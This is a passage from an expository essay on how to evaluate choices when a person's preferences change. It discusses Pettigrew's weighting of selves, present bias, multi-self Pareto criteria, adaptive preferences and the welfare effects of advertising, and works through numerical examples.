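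When the same selves exist whatever you choose, the zero point of each self's utility scale doesn't matter, because adding 6 to every utility one self assigns raises the total for every option by the same amount. Nagel's young man, whose values will change anyway, needs only a common unit to weigh youth against old age. Someone deciding whether to become a parent also needs a common zero, because the self who is a parent exists in only one of the outcomes.

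Pettigrew considers several ways to fix the scale. One comes from Harsanyi, who thought that we can compare people's preferences by imagining ourselves in their place. You would ask yourself, for instance, whether it would be worse to be your present self and lose your job, or to be your future self and see your child lose theirs. Enough answers to questions like this would put both selves' preferences on one scale. Pettigrew doubts that you can answer them, since Paul may be right that we can't imagine being a self so changed by experience.

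Another suggestion is to give each self's worst outcome a utility of 0 and its best outcome a utility of 1. Pettigrew objects with the example of Michael, who keeps imagining worse and worse horrors. Each new horror becomes his worst outcome and gets the 0, which raises the utility of everything between it and his best outcome, including a lemon ice cream. But imagining a new horror surely doesn't make ice cream more valuable to him.

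One possible way to compare the utilities of a person's present and future selves is to find things that matter equally to both. Jacob Ross has proposed a similar method for comparing moral theories. Pettigrew tries it on Aneri, who is choosing between careers as a police officer and a conservation officer, and who would come to value conformity more if she joined the police. Her feelings about chocolate and vanilla ice cream might not change. But a complete outcome also includes her career, and she would value every outcome in which she is a police officer more than she does now. Only the difference in value between eating chocolate and eating vanilla in otherwise identical lives stays the same, which gives the two selves' utilities a common unit but not a common zero.

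Pettigrew's own solution is to compare the change over time in how someone rates one outcome with the gap between their ratings of two outcomes at a single time. Suppose you currently rate parenthood at 4, a childless life at 8, and a childless life without close friends at 2. After becoming a parent, you judge that parenthood has risen in your estimation by as much as close friends used to add to a childless life. That is a rise of 6, which takes parenthood from 4 to 10. A second judgement of this kind, about another outcome, fixes the rest of your scale as a parent, including its zero.

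People make such comparisons, and this one is easier than imagining yourself into another person's mind. Still, the parent has to remember how strongly they used to feel, and you would have to predict the parent's judgement before you had any children. So Pettigrew's doubt about Harsanyi's method applies here too, though you could ask other parents how their feelings changed.

Rough answers will settle only cases where the options differ greatly. If the parent's rating could be anywhere from 9 to 11, the weight your present self needs for the childless life to score higher could be anywhere from 20% to about 43%. For the Unhappy Parent, who would go from 120 to 12, even a large error might not change the result.

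If no such comparison is possible, the theories lose different amounts:

| Theory | What it has to compare | What remains without a common scale |
|---|---|---|
| Sidgwick | Preferences of the present self only | Everything |
| Approval in hindsight | Options within each later self's ranking | Everything, including the cases where it gives no answer |
| Dorsey | Strengths of preferences that don't depend on the choice | Cases where those preferences agree, such as Faith's |
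| Bricker | Ratings across years and possible lives | Cases where the same selves exist whatever happens, and they agree |
| Bykvist | Ratings of each life by the self who lives it | With a common zero alone, liked lives still beat disliked ones |
| Pettigrew | Ratings by all the selves in each outcome | The same cases as Bricker, unless one self has all the weight |

The theories least affected by scepticism about comparisons between selves rely on a single self's ranking, and they did worst on the marriage case. A sceptic therefore has to accept some unattractive verdicts or give no answer in many of the hard cases.

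### Is this a theory of wellbeing?

Suppose you give three quarters of the weight to whichever self is making the decision. Before you have children, parenthood scores 5.5 and the childless life scores 8. If you become a parent anyway and recalculate, your new present self gets most of the weight, and parenthood scores 8.5 against 8. If these scores measured wellbeing, which life was better for you would depend on the date, even though neither life had changed. The word "now" in Sidgwick's formula causes the same problem.

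This is less of a problem for a theory of choice, because a choice happens at a particular time. But it lets people undo their own plans. If the pension scheme allowed it, Fernando might pay a fee now to commit his money to charity and another fee after retiring to get it back. Many decision theorists would call this irrational, but Pettigrew denies that being open to such exploitation makes someone irrational.

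Pettigrew's theory rests on the view that we benefit each self by making the world fit its values better, provided those values are morally permissible. This can be true even if that self never finds out. The weights then determine how to share benefits among selves who want different things. We could turn this into a measure of a whole life by fixing the weights permanently, but equal weights for every year would give us Bricker's theory. They would also prevent us from favouring the present self or giving a past self something in return.

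Repaying a past self also looks more like gratitude than a way of improving one's own life. In the nudge paper, Pettigrew accepts that choosing for one's other selves is partly prudential and partly moral. We criticise people who don't save for retirement as if they were selfish, and not only as if they had miscalculated. So the theory is probably best understood as an account of what we owe our other selves, which includes a view of each self's wellbeing but no fixed measure of how well a whole life goes.

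### The test for nudges

Pettigrew uses the weighted average to repair Thaler and Sunstein's test. In his version, a nudge is legitimate if the person's weighted values favour it both before and after it happens. The person sets the weights from their own point of view at each time.

If the person in the Unhappy Parent case gives their present self three quarters of the weight before the nudge, parenthood scores ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99 and staying child-free scores 120. The government therefore may not nudge them into adopting.

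The result is more surprising for the contented child-free person. Pettigrew supposes that they value child-free life at 12 and parenthood at 8, but would value parenthood at 128 if they adopted. With the same weights, parenthood scores ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38, well above 12. They would still favour it afterwards, so the nudge passes, even though this is the kind of nudge that made the original test look too permissive. To block it, the person would have to give their present self about 97% of the weight.

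Pettigrew can reply that the new test at least counts the earlier self's preferences, and that the person's own weights determine the result. The figure of 128 is also extreme. With the more modest numbers from the parenthood example, putting three quarters of the weight on the present self would be enough to make the nudge illegitimate. But the reply requires the government to know the weights. It could study what people say about their future selves and how they have chosen in the past, though Pettigrew admits that such knowledge is hard to get.

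Many people will never have thought about how much weight to give their past, present and future preferences. Pettigrew would then allow a nudge only if there were strong evidence that these people would choose weights that favoured it. Otherwise the government would be shaping its citizens' values, which Pettigrew compares to putting party propaganda in schools.

Pension nudges raise the same difficulty, because whether someone should save more depends on how much weight they give their retired self. Pettigrew thinks the government shouldn't nudge a worker to contribute more if the worker knows the arguments about saving and still thinks it rational to give that self very little weight. If providing for old age is the government's business whatever workers think, it should pass a law requiring them to save.

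## Requiring agreement among a person's earlier and later selves

Few people know how much weight to give each of their selves, but sometimes they don't need to. If the same selves will exist whatever a person does, and all of them prefer the same option, that option has the highest weighted average whatever the weights. Economists have used this idea the most, usually for smaller changes than conversion or parenthood. Shefrin (2025) notes in a survey chapter that economists who speak of changing utility functions typically mean that people seem to change their minds, for instance by putting a task off until tomorrow and then putting it off again.

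### The person as a series of decision-makers

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether people will keep to their own plans when nothing unexpected happens. Suppose someone plans how to spread a fixed stock of goods over their life and can revise the plan later. Whether they stick to it depends on why they care less about some dates than others. The weight Strotz gives to drinking champagne next September 26 may depend on the date itself, because it is his birthday, or on how far away it is. If distance matters, the weight may well rise as the day approaches.

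Strotz showed that when the weight people give to a date depends on how far away it is, they keep to their plans only if they discount the future at a constant rate, so that each extra year of delay reduces the weight by the same proportion. The relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is then the same in 1957 as it was in 1956. Anyone whose weights fall more steeply over the near future than over the distant future will want to revise the plan as the distant future gets closer. People who don't foresee this keep abandoning their plans, and Strotz calls them spendthrifts. Those who do can bind themselves in advance or settle for the best plan that they will actually follow. Strotz bound himself by having his salary spread over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have earned interest by being paid sooner.

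Strotz described the person over time as "an infinity of individuals". He compared them to a family of brothers in which the eldest divides up the yearly income from an estate. Each year the eldest dies and the next brother, who has his own favourites, takes over. Economists usually want to respect the consumer's own choices, but here they would first have to decide which of the person's selves counts as the consumer.

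The formula that most economists now use for such conflicts came from a model of actual families. In 1968, Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak used it to describe how much each generation cares about its descendants. Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), applied it to a single person, whose selves at different dates play a game in which each controls spending on its own turn. If u stands for how good a period is in itself, the person at time t ranks plans by:

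Uₜ = uₜ + β(δuₜ₊₁ + δ²uₜ₊₂ + δ³uₜ₊₃ + …)

Here δ represents ordinary patience and lowers the weight by the same proportion for each further period. β represents present bias and lowers the weight of everything that isn't happening now. When β equals 1, there is no bias. With β at 0.6 and δ at 0.99, which Laibson uses for illustration, the weights for successive periods are 1, 0.594, 0.588 and 0.582. A pleasure loses about 41% of its value when it is put off from this period to the next, but only 1% with each further period of delay.

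The person uses the same formula every day, but their ranking changes because "now" moves. Suppose that β is one half, δ is 1, and some unpleasant task would cost you 6 tomorrow and bring you 10 the day after:

| Who is judging | Cost of the task | Benefit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| You today | −3 | +5 | +2 |
| You tomorrow | −6 | +5 | −1 |
| You the day after | 0 (past) | +10 | +10 |

Today you resolve to do the task, and tomorrow you don't do it.

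### Asking every self

The multi-self Pareto criterion adapts a test that economists often use for groups. One option beats another if at least one self prefers it and no self prefers the other. O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), trace the criterion to work on saving by Steven Goldman in 1979 and 1980 and by Laibson in 1994. We only have to know which option each self prefers, so we don't have to weight the selves or measure their preferences on a common scale.

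Requiring agreement among all your selves gives no ranking for the task. Today you prefer doing it, tomorrow you will prefer not to, and the day after you will again prefer doing it. O'Donoghue and Rabin find the criterion "too strong" because one dissenting self can block a verdict that nearly all the others support.

Still, it isn't empty, as one of their own examples illustrates. You have a coupon for one film over the next four Saturdays. The cinema is showing a mediocre film, then a good one, then a great one, and finally one with Johnny Depp. They are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to you on the day. With β at one half, and no value placed on films you have already seen, your four selves rate them like this:

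| | Mediocre | Good | Great | Depp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Saturday | 3 | 2.5 | 4 | 6.5 |
| Second Saturday | 0 | 5 | 4 | 6.5 |
| Third Saturday | 0 | 0 | 8 | 6.5 |
| Fourth Saturday | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13 |

Someone who overestimates their self-control plans to wait for the Depp film, but gives in on the third Saturday and sees the great film. Someone who understands their weakness does worse. They know they would give in on the third Saturday, so on the second they would be choosing between the good film now (5) and the great one later (4), and would take the good one. On the first Saturday, they are therefore choosing between the mediocre film now (3) and the good one later (2.5), so they see the mediocre film.

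All four selves would rather the person had seen the Depp film than the mediocre one, so the criterion ranks it higher. No self could bring that about, because none could control what later selves would do. But the criterion can't rank the Depp film above the great one, because the self on the third Saturday, unlike the other three, doesn't prefer it.

### Dropping the present bias

O'Donoghue and Rabin prefer a long-run criterion. They evaluate choices from a fictitious earlier period, when the person has nothing to decide and no reason to favour one later date over another. This amounts to setting β to 1. The task is then worth −6 + 10 = +4, so by this criterion you should do it, and you should wait for the Depp film.

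George Akerlof also treated the extra weight people put on today's costs as a kind of illusion, and their long-run preferences as the true ones. Strotz thought that a person who knows the facts can probably decide how much to save over the rest of their life as well as the state could, as long as the plan starts a couple of years from now.

The obvious objection is that a majority vote among your selves can overrule the one who has to do the work, on the matter that concerns that self most. Tomorrow you will have to do the task, and you will think it isn't worth it. The other selves' support for doing it is less impressive than it looks, since on the day after, you get the benefit and have no work left to do.

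But the long-run criterion doesn't depend on how many of your selves favour each option. It counts tomorrow's cost at the full 6, as you will feel it tomorrow, and overrules only your view at the time that a benefit one day later is worth half as much, which is a fairly narrow thing to overrule. It is harder to say whether that view is a mistake. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, point out that this can be argued either way. Perhaps people judge better at a distance, away from temptation. Or perhaps they can appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them, and over-intellectualise at a distance.

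Bernheim and Rangel doubt that people's choices can settle whether to respect the decision a person makes the day before or the one they make at the time. If we asked the person, they would have to answer before the moment arrives, so their answer would be another judgement made at a distance. Going by what the person usually chooses does not help either, because the result depends on what we count. The person takes the long-run view at most dates, but the short-run view may win if we count the choices people actually face, because so many of those are about what to do right now.

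Some economists evaluate welfare from the first self's point of view. Laibson studies assets that are hard to sell quickly, such as houses and pensions, which protect savings from a person's later selves. Credit cards and similar loans undo this protection. Laibson measures the harm by the one-off payment that would persuade the current self to accept a world with instant credit. The payment is 9% of a year's output when β is 0.6 and 1.6% when β is 0.8. Rasmusen says that Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi also maximise the first self's utility when they argue that cigarette taxes can make smokers better off.

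The first self and the long-run criterion agree on the task because both its cost and its benefit lie in the future. If the cost fell today, the task would be worth −1 to the first self but still +4 under the long-run criterion. An economist who defers to the first self therefore needs to justify their choice of starting date.

The long-run criterion also relies on the fact that, under present bias, a person's selves agree about how good a film or how unpleasant a task is on the day and differ only in where they stand in time. Removing the bias therefore leaves values they all share. But Nagel's young man and his older self disagree about whether risk and security are worth having at all, and setting β to 1 would not change that.

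### Options that a person never chooses

Bernheim and Rangel's own proposal, published in 2009, relies on a person's choices without dividing the person into selves. One option counts as better than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. This must hold regardless of circumstances that might sway the decision without changing the options themselves, such as the date of the choice, the order of a list or which option is the default. We don't have to decide what the person truly wants, or whether they have any stable wants.

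The rule can't produce a cycle. Suppose that a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a. If the person is offered all three, they can't choose b because a is available, c because b is available, or a because c is available. But they have to choose something, so the cycle is impossible. The same argument works for a cycle of any length. It assumes that we know what the person would choose from the whole set. If we knew only their choices between pairs, we might find them choosing a over b, b over c, and c over a.

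The rule also never ranks an option below another in the same set if the person would choose it from that set in at least one circumstance. Bernheim and Rangel prove that every other rule with this property ranks fewer pairs of options. When a person's choices are consistent, the rule gives the same ranking as ordinary welfare economics, and when the inconsistencies are small, it gives a similar one.

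Requiring agreement leaves many pairs of options unranked. In an example loosely based on an experiment, a shopper takes strawberry jam whenever there is only one other flavour, but takes nothing when there are thirty, so neither strawberry jam nor going without ranks above the other. Doing the task and not doing it are also unranked, because you would commit to it today if you could but refuse it tomorrow.

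In the film case, the rule is less informative than agreement among the selves. The person who understands their own weakness chooses the mediocre film while the Depp film is still available, so the rule doesn't rank the Depp film above it, even though all four selves prefer the Depp film. This seems wrong, because the person chooses the mediocre film out of distrust of their later selves, not because they like it, so respecting the choice doesn't respect their preferences.

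This weakness gets worse over longer periods. Bernheim and Rangel consider someone with present bias who foresees their own later choices. They show that one plan beats another for this person only if it scores higher from the first day even when we apply the bias to it again for every period of delay, and to the other plan only once. The Depp film then scores 13 × ½ × ½ × ½, or about 1.6, against 3 for the mediocre film. Even with a mild daily bias of 0.95, a benefit thirty days away counts for only about a fifth of its value. Bernheim and Rangel accept that the rule may therefore help with a week's procrastination but not with saving for retirement.

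They suggest making the rule more decisive by excluding some choices, most clearly those made by people who misunderstand their options. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes step into the road after looking only to the left, but this doesn't mean they want to be hit by a car. Evidence of inattention or confusion can justify ignoring a choice without replacing the person's aims with somebody else's.

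A bolder suggestion is to count only decisions that a person makes all at once and can't later undo. The Depp film then beats the mediocre one, because the person would commit to it on the first Saturday. The great film and the Depp film remain unranked. But for someone spreading a sum of money over their whole life, this rule makes the first self's favourite plan the only optimal one. If two plans differ in what the person spends today, the person can choose between them only today, so the later selves never get to choose. The result therefore has little to do with the first self's judgement. Bernheim and Rangel see some support here for the long-run criterion, because the bias of a very short first period makes little difference to a long life.

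The usual version of the multi-self Pareto criterion has the opposite fault. It assumes that no self cares about the past. As Bernheim and Rangel note, a plan to consume nothing until the last day of life and everything on that day always passes the criterion, because any other plan would leave the last self with less. It passes even for people with no present bias, who would never choose it.

### When the choice decides which selves exist

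You will exist tomorrow, with the same present bias, whether or not you do a task today, so it is clear which selves have to agree. But if you are deciding whether to marry, your choice determines whether your married self or your single self will ever exist, and we have to decide which of them to ask.

With a fixed group, agreement can't be circular as long as each self's own ranking is consistent. Suppose the group agreed that a is better than b, b better than c, and c better than a. At least one self would have to prefer a to b. Since no self objects to the other two verdicts, that self would also rank b at least as high as c and c at least as high as a. It would therefore rank b at least as high as a, which contradicts its preference for a.

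It might seem enough to ask only the two selves who would lead the lives being compared, as Dominance does. But that is how Bykvist arrives at a cycle of three lives. Suppose you could live on the coast, in the city or on a farm, and each life would give you different preferences. Higher numbers mark the lives you would prefer:

| | Coast | City | Farm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged if you live on the coast | 2 | 1 | 3 |
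| Judged if you live in the city | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Judged if you live on the farm | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Each row is a perfectly consistent ranking. Now compare the lives in pairs:

1. On the coast you would prefer the coast to the city (2 against 1), and in the city you would too (3 against 2). So the coast is better than the city.
2. In the city you would prefer the city to the farm (2 against 1), and on the farm you would too (3 against 2). So the city is better than the farm.
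3. On the farm you would prefer the farm to the coast (2 against 1), and on the coast you would too (3 against 2). So the farm is better than the coast.

Whichever life you choose, another is better according to both selves involved. Bykvist allows that philosophers dispute whether "better than" can form a cycle, but a theory that implies such a cycle is little use to someone deciding where to live, since no choice is best.

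The circle arises because each comparison counts the preferences of a different pair of selves and leaves out the one who disagrees. The farmer, for example, ranks the city far above the coast, but we ignore that preference when we compare those two. If we required all three selves to agree in every comparison, the circle would disappear, but we could no longer rank any option above another. We would also be counting the preferences of every possible self, which Bricker rejected.

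We could instead require agreement only among the selves who exist in both lives. In a decision about where to live, these are the self who is choosing and any earlier ones. If we exclude the earlier selves, we are back to Sidgwick's formula. Each way of choosing whose agreement counts therefore brings back an earlier difficulty. The diagonal rule avoids the circularity. If the numbers above are on a common scale, it gives every life a 2, so it permits you to live in any of the places.

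### Informative agreement and the status quo

Agreement tells us most when the same selves will exist either way and the options cover more than one decision. Suppose the unpleasant task is exercise, which costs 6 on the day and brings 10 the next day. With β at one half, you would never exercise when the time came, because −6 + 5 is −1. Now compare never exercising with a commitment to exercise on two days running:

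- On the first day, you pay 6 and look forward to a net 4 the next day and 10 the day after, so the commitment is worth −6 + ½(4) + ½(10) = +1.
- On the second day, you collect 10, pay 6 and look forward to another 10, so it is worth 10 − 6 + ½(10) = +9.
- On the third day, you collect 10.

All three selves prefer the commitment to doing nothing, although each of the two who have to exercise would rather skip their own turn. This is good evidence that the commitment is better for you, and it doesn't require us to call anyone's present bias a mistake or decide how much each self matters. The result also suggests that economists may miss agreement if they consider only one act at a time.

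A lack of agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement. It doesn't show that the options are equally good, and it is no reason to leave things as they are. Two workers might have the same preferences and the same present bias, but only one already pays into a savings scheme every month. Each worker's selves disagree about whether saving is worth it. If their employer changes nothing without the consent of every self, the first worker will keep saving and the second will keep spending, only because they started with different arrangements.

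Bernheim and Rangel's rule has a similar limit when it counts all of a person's choices. If a change affects only how the options are presented, its effect on welfare is always ambiguous, because the rule ranks no available option above one the person would pick under either presentation. So an employer can't use the rule to decide whether to enrol workers in a pension automatically and let them opt out, or wait for them to sign up. The employer must still choose a default, and doing so requires evidence that one of the worker's choices rests on a misunderstanding, or a reason to favour some of the worker's selves over others.

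## How economists treat tastes that depend on what people consume

A worker whose employer enrols them in a savings scheme may get used to living on less and lose some of the wish to spend. Removing present bias would not deal with this change, because the worker now enjoys different things. Economists call preferences endogenous when they depend on the choices, policies or goods under evaluation. Such preferences make it hard to judge an economy by how well it gives people what they prefer. Von Weizsäcker (2013), in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, compares the problem to measuring a table with a rod whose length depends on the table. Von Weizsäcker thinks economists have clung to the assumption of fixed preferences because they saw no other way to judge welfare by individuals' own preferences.

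### Fixed tastes and accumulated experience

Alfred Marshall observed that the more good music people hear, the more they are likely to want, and put this down to a change in the listener. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, argue that the listener's tastes needn't change at all. On their account, people don't ultimately want concert tickets. They want music appreciation, which they produce for themselves out of time and experience:

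M = M(t, S)

Here t is time spent listening and S is "music capital", the skill and knowledge built up by earlier listening. More capital makes each hour of listening more productive.

Suppose an hour of listening costs someone £12 in lost wages. As a novice they get one unit of appreciation from it, and with experience they get three. The cost of a unit has then fallen from £12 to £4, so they consume more units, just as they would buy more apples if apples got cheaper. Their listening time may rise or fall. If they go from one unit to six, it rises from one hour to two, but if they go to only two units, it falls to forty minutes.

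Heroin works the opposite way, because each use reduces the euphoria from later doses. Suppose one dose used to give a user four units of euphoria and now gives one. Each unit now costs four times as much, so the user settles for two units, which take two doses. Their tastes haven't changed, but they use twice as much heroin and get half as much euphoria.

If underlying tastes stay fixed, as Stigler and Becker argue, economists can use the same tastes to evaluate the welfare of a novice and a music lover, or of a drug user before and after addiction. Stigler and Becker conclude that a person who correctly foresees the effects of heroin and uses it anyway would be worse off if someone stopped them. That follows from their model, but it depends heavily on the assumption that the person foresees the effects correctly.

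Their treatment of advertising causes more trouble for a theory of welfare. They say an advertisement lowers the price of what people really want by making them believe, "correctly or incorrectly", that a product delivers more of it. Whether the belief is true doesn't matter for predicting sales. But if an advertisement persuades someone that a useless tonic improves their health, they have not obtained health more cheaply.

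It is hard to say what would refute the general claim that tastes are fixed and much the same for everyone. Stigler and Becker admit that it can't be proved directly, and they list several things it doesn't yet explain, such as the rarity of polygynous societies in the modern era. They ask readers to judge it by whether it produces more useful explanations than its rivals. The individual models are easier to test. They predict that heavy use of a harmful drug responds little to its price, whereas time spent on a beneficial habit such as music responds a lot. If heroin users cut back sharply when the price rose, that would be evidence against the model of euphoria. Yet an economist could then propose some other kind of capital and keep the general claim.

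A correlation between experience and consumption also has several possible explanations. *Demand* (2011) reports Italian survey data in which people who take part in musical activities listen to all kinds of music, while others listen selectively to popular music. The participants may have acquired skill, their tastes may have changed, or they may have discovered by listening what they liked all along, which economists call learning by consuming.

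The approach is least convincing when people change their ideals. Nagel's young man may grow better at enjoying security, but he will also come to think that security is worth having. We could say that he always wanted self-respect, and that security has become a more efficient way for him to produce it. That would put the young man and the old man on a common scale, as Bricker and Pettigrew need. But the scale would come from our redescription, since we can't tell from either man's choices how much self-respect he gets.

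### Paths on which every step is an improvement

Von Weizsäcker accepts that preferences change with consumption, but thinks we can still use them to measure welfare if we know how they change. *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences* (von Weizsäcker 2005) therefore compares two bundles of goods indirectly, by whether a person could get from one to the other through a series of changes, each of which they would welcome at the time.

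This would be a poor test if such a series could lead back to where it began. Suppose three bundles are worth 10, 11 and 13 to someone, leaving aside the effects of habit. They are attached to what they have, so they move only if they gain more than 2. From the bundle worth 10 they will move to the one worth 13 and stay there. From the bundle worth 11 they won't move at all. Every move takes them to a bundle worth more, so no series of moves can return to its start.

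Now suppose they get bored with whatever they have, and will accept any loss below 3 for a change. They move from 13 to 11, then from 11 to 10, and then back to 13. Each move is an improvement by their tastes at the time, yet they end up with the bundle they started with.

Von Weizsäcker calls preferences adaptive if a person who prefers y to x when used to x still prefers y to x once used to y. Under this definition, people can grow attached to what they consume, but they can't tire of it so much that they want to switch back. Fixed preferences always meet the definition. It is purely formal, whereas Jon Elster uses the same term for the preferences of people who stop wanting what they can't get.

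A person with adaptive preferences won't circle back to a bundle they gave up, provided we can give each bundle a score that is highest when the person is used to that bundle. The person moves only to a bundle with a higher score by their present tastes, and getting used to it can only raise its score further. The score of what they have therefore rises with each move, so they can't return to an earlier bundle.

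Without such a score, the condition isn't enough. In the earlier example of the coast, the city and the farm, the person would welcome each move from coast to farm to city and back to the coast, both before and after making it. Their preferences are adaptive, but they can go round for ever. Von Weizsäcker gives a table with exactly this structure, and excludes it with further conditions:

- Continuity: small changes in the goods or in the person's tastes don't suddenly reverse a preference.
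- Non-satiation: a bundle with more of every good is always better.
- Regularity: with two goods, draw a curve through all the bundles that a person likes exactly as much as a given one. If their tastes change, the new curve through that bundle either coincides with the old one or meets it nowhere else.

With more than two goods, von Weizsäcker also requires that if a person can get from x to z by way of y, they can also get there by way of some mixture of x and z. The idea is that people who resist change shouldn't need to pass through a bundle that isn't between the two.

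### An index of what people can reach

Under these conditions, adaptive preferences rule out circles. If a person's spending on a fixed budget also settles into the same pattern whatever tastes they began with, we can give every bundle x a number, V(x), that doesn't depend on their tastes. A path of improvements leads from x to y exactly when V(y) is higher than V(x).

A simplified version of von Weizsäcker's two-good example shows how the index works. Someone eats meat and fish, and the more of either they have been eating, the more they care about it. With suitable numbers, a person who is used to a bundle will exchange it for another only if:

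(old meat ÷ new meat) + (old fish ÷ new fish) < 2

The index is then meat × fish. If two positive numbers add up to less than 2, their product is less than 1, so every exchange the person accepts must raise the index. A series of accepted exchanges therefore can't return them to the amounts of meat and fish they started with.

Suppose they now have 4 kilos of meat and 1 of fish a month. They would refuse 2 of meat and 5 of fish, because 4/2 + 1/5 = 2.2. But they can get there in two steps:

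| Change offered | Sum of ratios | Index before and after |
|---|---|---|
| From 4 meat, 1 fish to 3 meat, 2 fish | 4/3 + 1/2 ≈ 1.83 | 4 → 6 |
| From 3 meat, 2 fish to 2 meat, 5 fish | 3/2 + 2/5 = 1.90 | 6 → 10 |

Once a person is used to eating more fish, they welcome a change they would have refused at the start. The same habits make people respond more to prices in the long run. In this example, if meat becomes four times as expensive relative to fish, the ratio of meat to fish the person eats first falls to half its original level, then to a quarter as their tastes adjust. Economists can therefore estimate the index from what people buy after they have had time to adapt.

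Von Weizsäcker needs one assumption that compares lives with different tastes in order to treat a higher index as better for the person. This assumption, the Improvement Axiom, holds that people would rather follow a path of improvements than stay where they are, even knowing that their tastes will change, provided they don't expect to end up back where they started. Von Weizsäcker considers this a weak assumption that everyday life supports.

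The axiom is plausible for meat and fish but less so for ideals. Nagel's young man might welcome a slightly safer job, then a slightly larger pension, and find after twenty years that he has become the person he despised. If he had seen the whole path in advance, he might well have refused to take the first step, but the axiom implies that he would prefer to take it. Taking Bricker's complacency pill in small doses raised the same worry.

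The other conditions also limit what the theorem covers. Marriages and careers don't come in small quantities, and von Weizsäcker notes that the 2005 proof can't simply be carried over to goods that come only in whole units. The theorem also requires spending to settle into one pattern. This condition fails if people can get stuck in different habits, so that one person keeps smoking while another with the same budget never starts. Von Weizsäcker accepts that such a person may end up with a bundle that is better than similar ones but much worse than a very different one.

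Boredom is common, which also raises doubts about whether people's preferences are adaptive. Von Weizsäcker replies that someone who wants fish after several days of meat merely likes variety, and that we find stable habits if we look at longer periods. This reply works for meals but less well for people who tire of every job after five years, since a period long enough to average out their restlessness would take up much of their working life. Von Weizsäcker also offers the success of Western society over several centuries as a kind of proof that preferences are adaptive. But to call that history a success, rather than a series of changes that led back to where they began, we must already be able to tell when people are better off.

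Von Weizsäcker also applies the theory to politics. He thinks majorities tend to vote for the status quo, while entrepreneurs in a market can introduce products that most people would have rejected but later come to approve of. If preferences are adaptive, though, people will tend to favour whatever they are used to. As with nudges, their later approval is then weak evidence that the product was an improvement. The index could supply better evidence, but only where its conditions hold.

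### Vanberg's alternative

The economist Viktor Vanberg bases his evaluation on people's choices instead of their utilities. He holds that a transaction or a political rule gets its legitimacy from the voluntary and informed agreement of the people concerned. They can base that agreement only on the preferences they have at the time, so it doesn't matter that these will change. In his view, experts may tell people how their tastes are likely to develop, but may not overrule their choices.

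Information may not be enough, though. Scott Halpern and colleagues (2013) asked terminally ill patients to choose between comfort care and treatment to extend life. When the form already had comfort care ticked, 77% chose it, compared with 66% when neither box was ticked and 43% when life extension was ticked. The researchers then told the patients about the different forms and let them change their minds, but only two of 132 did.

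Vanberg could correctly reply that the patients were free to choose both times. But somebody had to design the form, and if the patients would have agreed to either version, their agreement can't show which was better for them. Vanberg's approach is more useful for deciding who may choose on a person's behalf than for working out how well off that person is.

### Advertising judged by the tastes before and after it

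Economists may sometimes not need to choose between people's old and new tastes, because both lead to the same conclusion. Dixit and Norman's *Advertising and Welfare* (1976; published in a journal in 1978) finds that firms advertise too much, even judged by the tastes that the advertising creates.

Suppose a monopolist sells 1,000 bottles of perfume at £10 each, and each bottle costs £6 to make. A further £500 of advertising would let the firm sell 1,010 bottles at £10.50. Its profit before paying for the campaign would rise from £4,000 to £4,545, so the firm would gain £45 after paying for it.

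But £500 of the extra income comes from charging 50p more for the 1,000 bottles that people would have bought anyway. This money moves from the customers to the firm without creating anything. All that society gets for the advertising is ten more bottles of perfume. By the old tastes, each of these is worth slightly less than £10 to the person who buys it. By the new tastes, each is worth slightly more than £10.50:

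| | By the old tastes | By the new tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Value of ten more bottles, less the cost of making them | about £40 | about £45 |
| Cost of the advertising | −£500 | −£500 |
| Result for society | about −£460 | about −£455 |

For any small increase in advertising, the result by either standard is roughly:

change in welfare ≈ change in profit − (quantity sold × rise in price)

A profit-maximizing firm advertises until a little more would add nothing to its profit. At that point the first term is zero, but the second still counts against the advertising, so society would gain if the firm did slightly less. The argument requires advertising to raise the price. If it lowered the price, perhaps because the firm could make larger quantities more cheaply, customers would gain and the firm might advertise too little. Dixit and Norman find that the case against advertising gets stronger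 when several firms compete.

Like the multi-self Pareto criterion, this method never has to compare the strength of the old tastes with that of the new ones.

Fisher and McGowan (1979) soon disputed the result in a comment also titled *Advertising and Welfare*, and Dixit and Norman (1979) replied in the same issue of the *Bell Journal of Economics*. Much of the wider disagreement concerns Dixit and Norman's assumption that advertising gives people no utility directly, which Goddard (1996) points out in *Advertising and Consumer Welfare*. If customers enjoy perfume more after a campaign has made it glamorous, neither column of the table includes this gain, because each uses the same tastes to judge the world with and without the campaign.

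Bykvist's argument against Dominance shows why this matters. A person might prefer life without the campaign whichever life they led, yet feel neutral about that life if they led it and like life with the campaign if they led that one. Dixit and Norman's method then ranks life without the campaign higher, while the diagonal rule ranks life with it higher. A defender of their method can answer that the diagonal rule requires comparing feelings held under different tastes, which Dixit and Norman set out to avoid. That is a fair reason to leave the gain out of the calculation, but it doesn't justify assuming that the gain is zero.

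The direct effect may also be a loss. Goddard discusses work by Julian Alston, James Chalfant and Nicholas Piggott, who included the direct effect in their estimates for Australian meat advertising. Their estimated loss to consumers was more than ten times the loss under Dixit and Norman's method, and the difference turned a net benefit to society into a net loss. Perhaps advertising sometimes leaves people needing more meat to feel as satisfied as they did before.

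Shapiro (1980) found a different gap, which arises when there is more than one consumer. Suppose there is a single bottle of perfume. Ann values it at £10 and Bea at £8, so Ann buys it. A campaign then raises Bea's valuation to £20, so she buys it instead. Judged by the later tastes, moving the bottle from Ann to Bea is a gain of £10, which Dixit and Norman's analysis leaves out. Such gains can matter even for a small campaign if it greatly changes the tastes of the few people it reaches. Judged by the earlier tastes, the move is a loss of £2. Shapiro's objection therefore weakens the claim that advertising is bad by both standards, but it barely affects the verdict by the earlier tastes.

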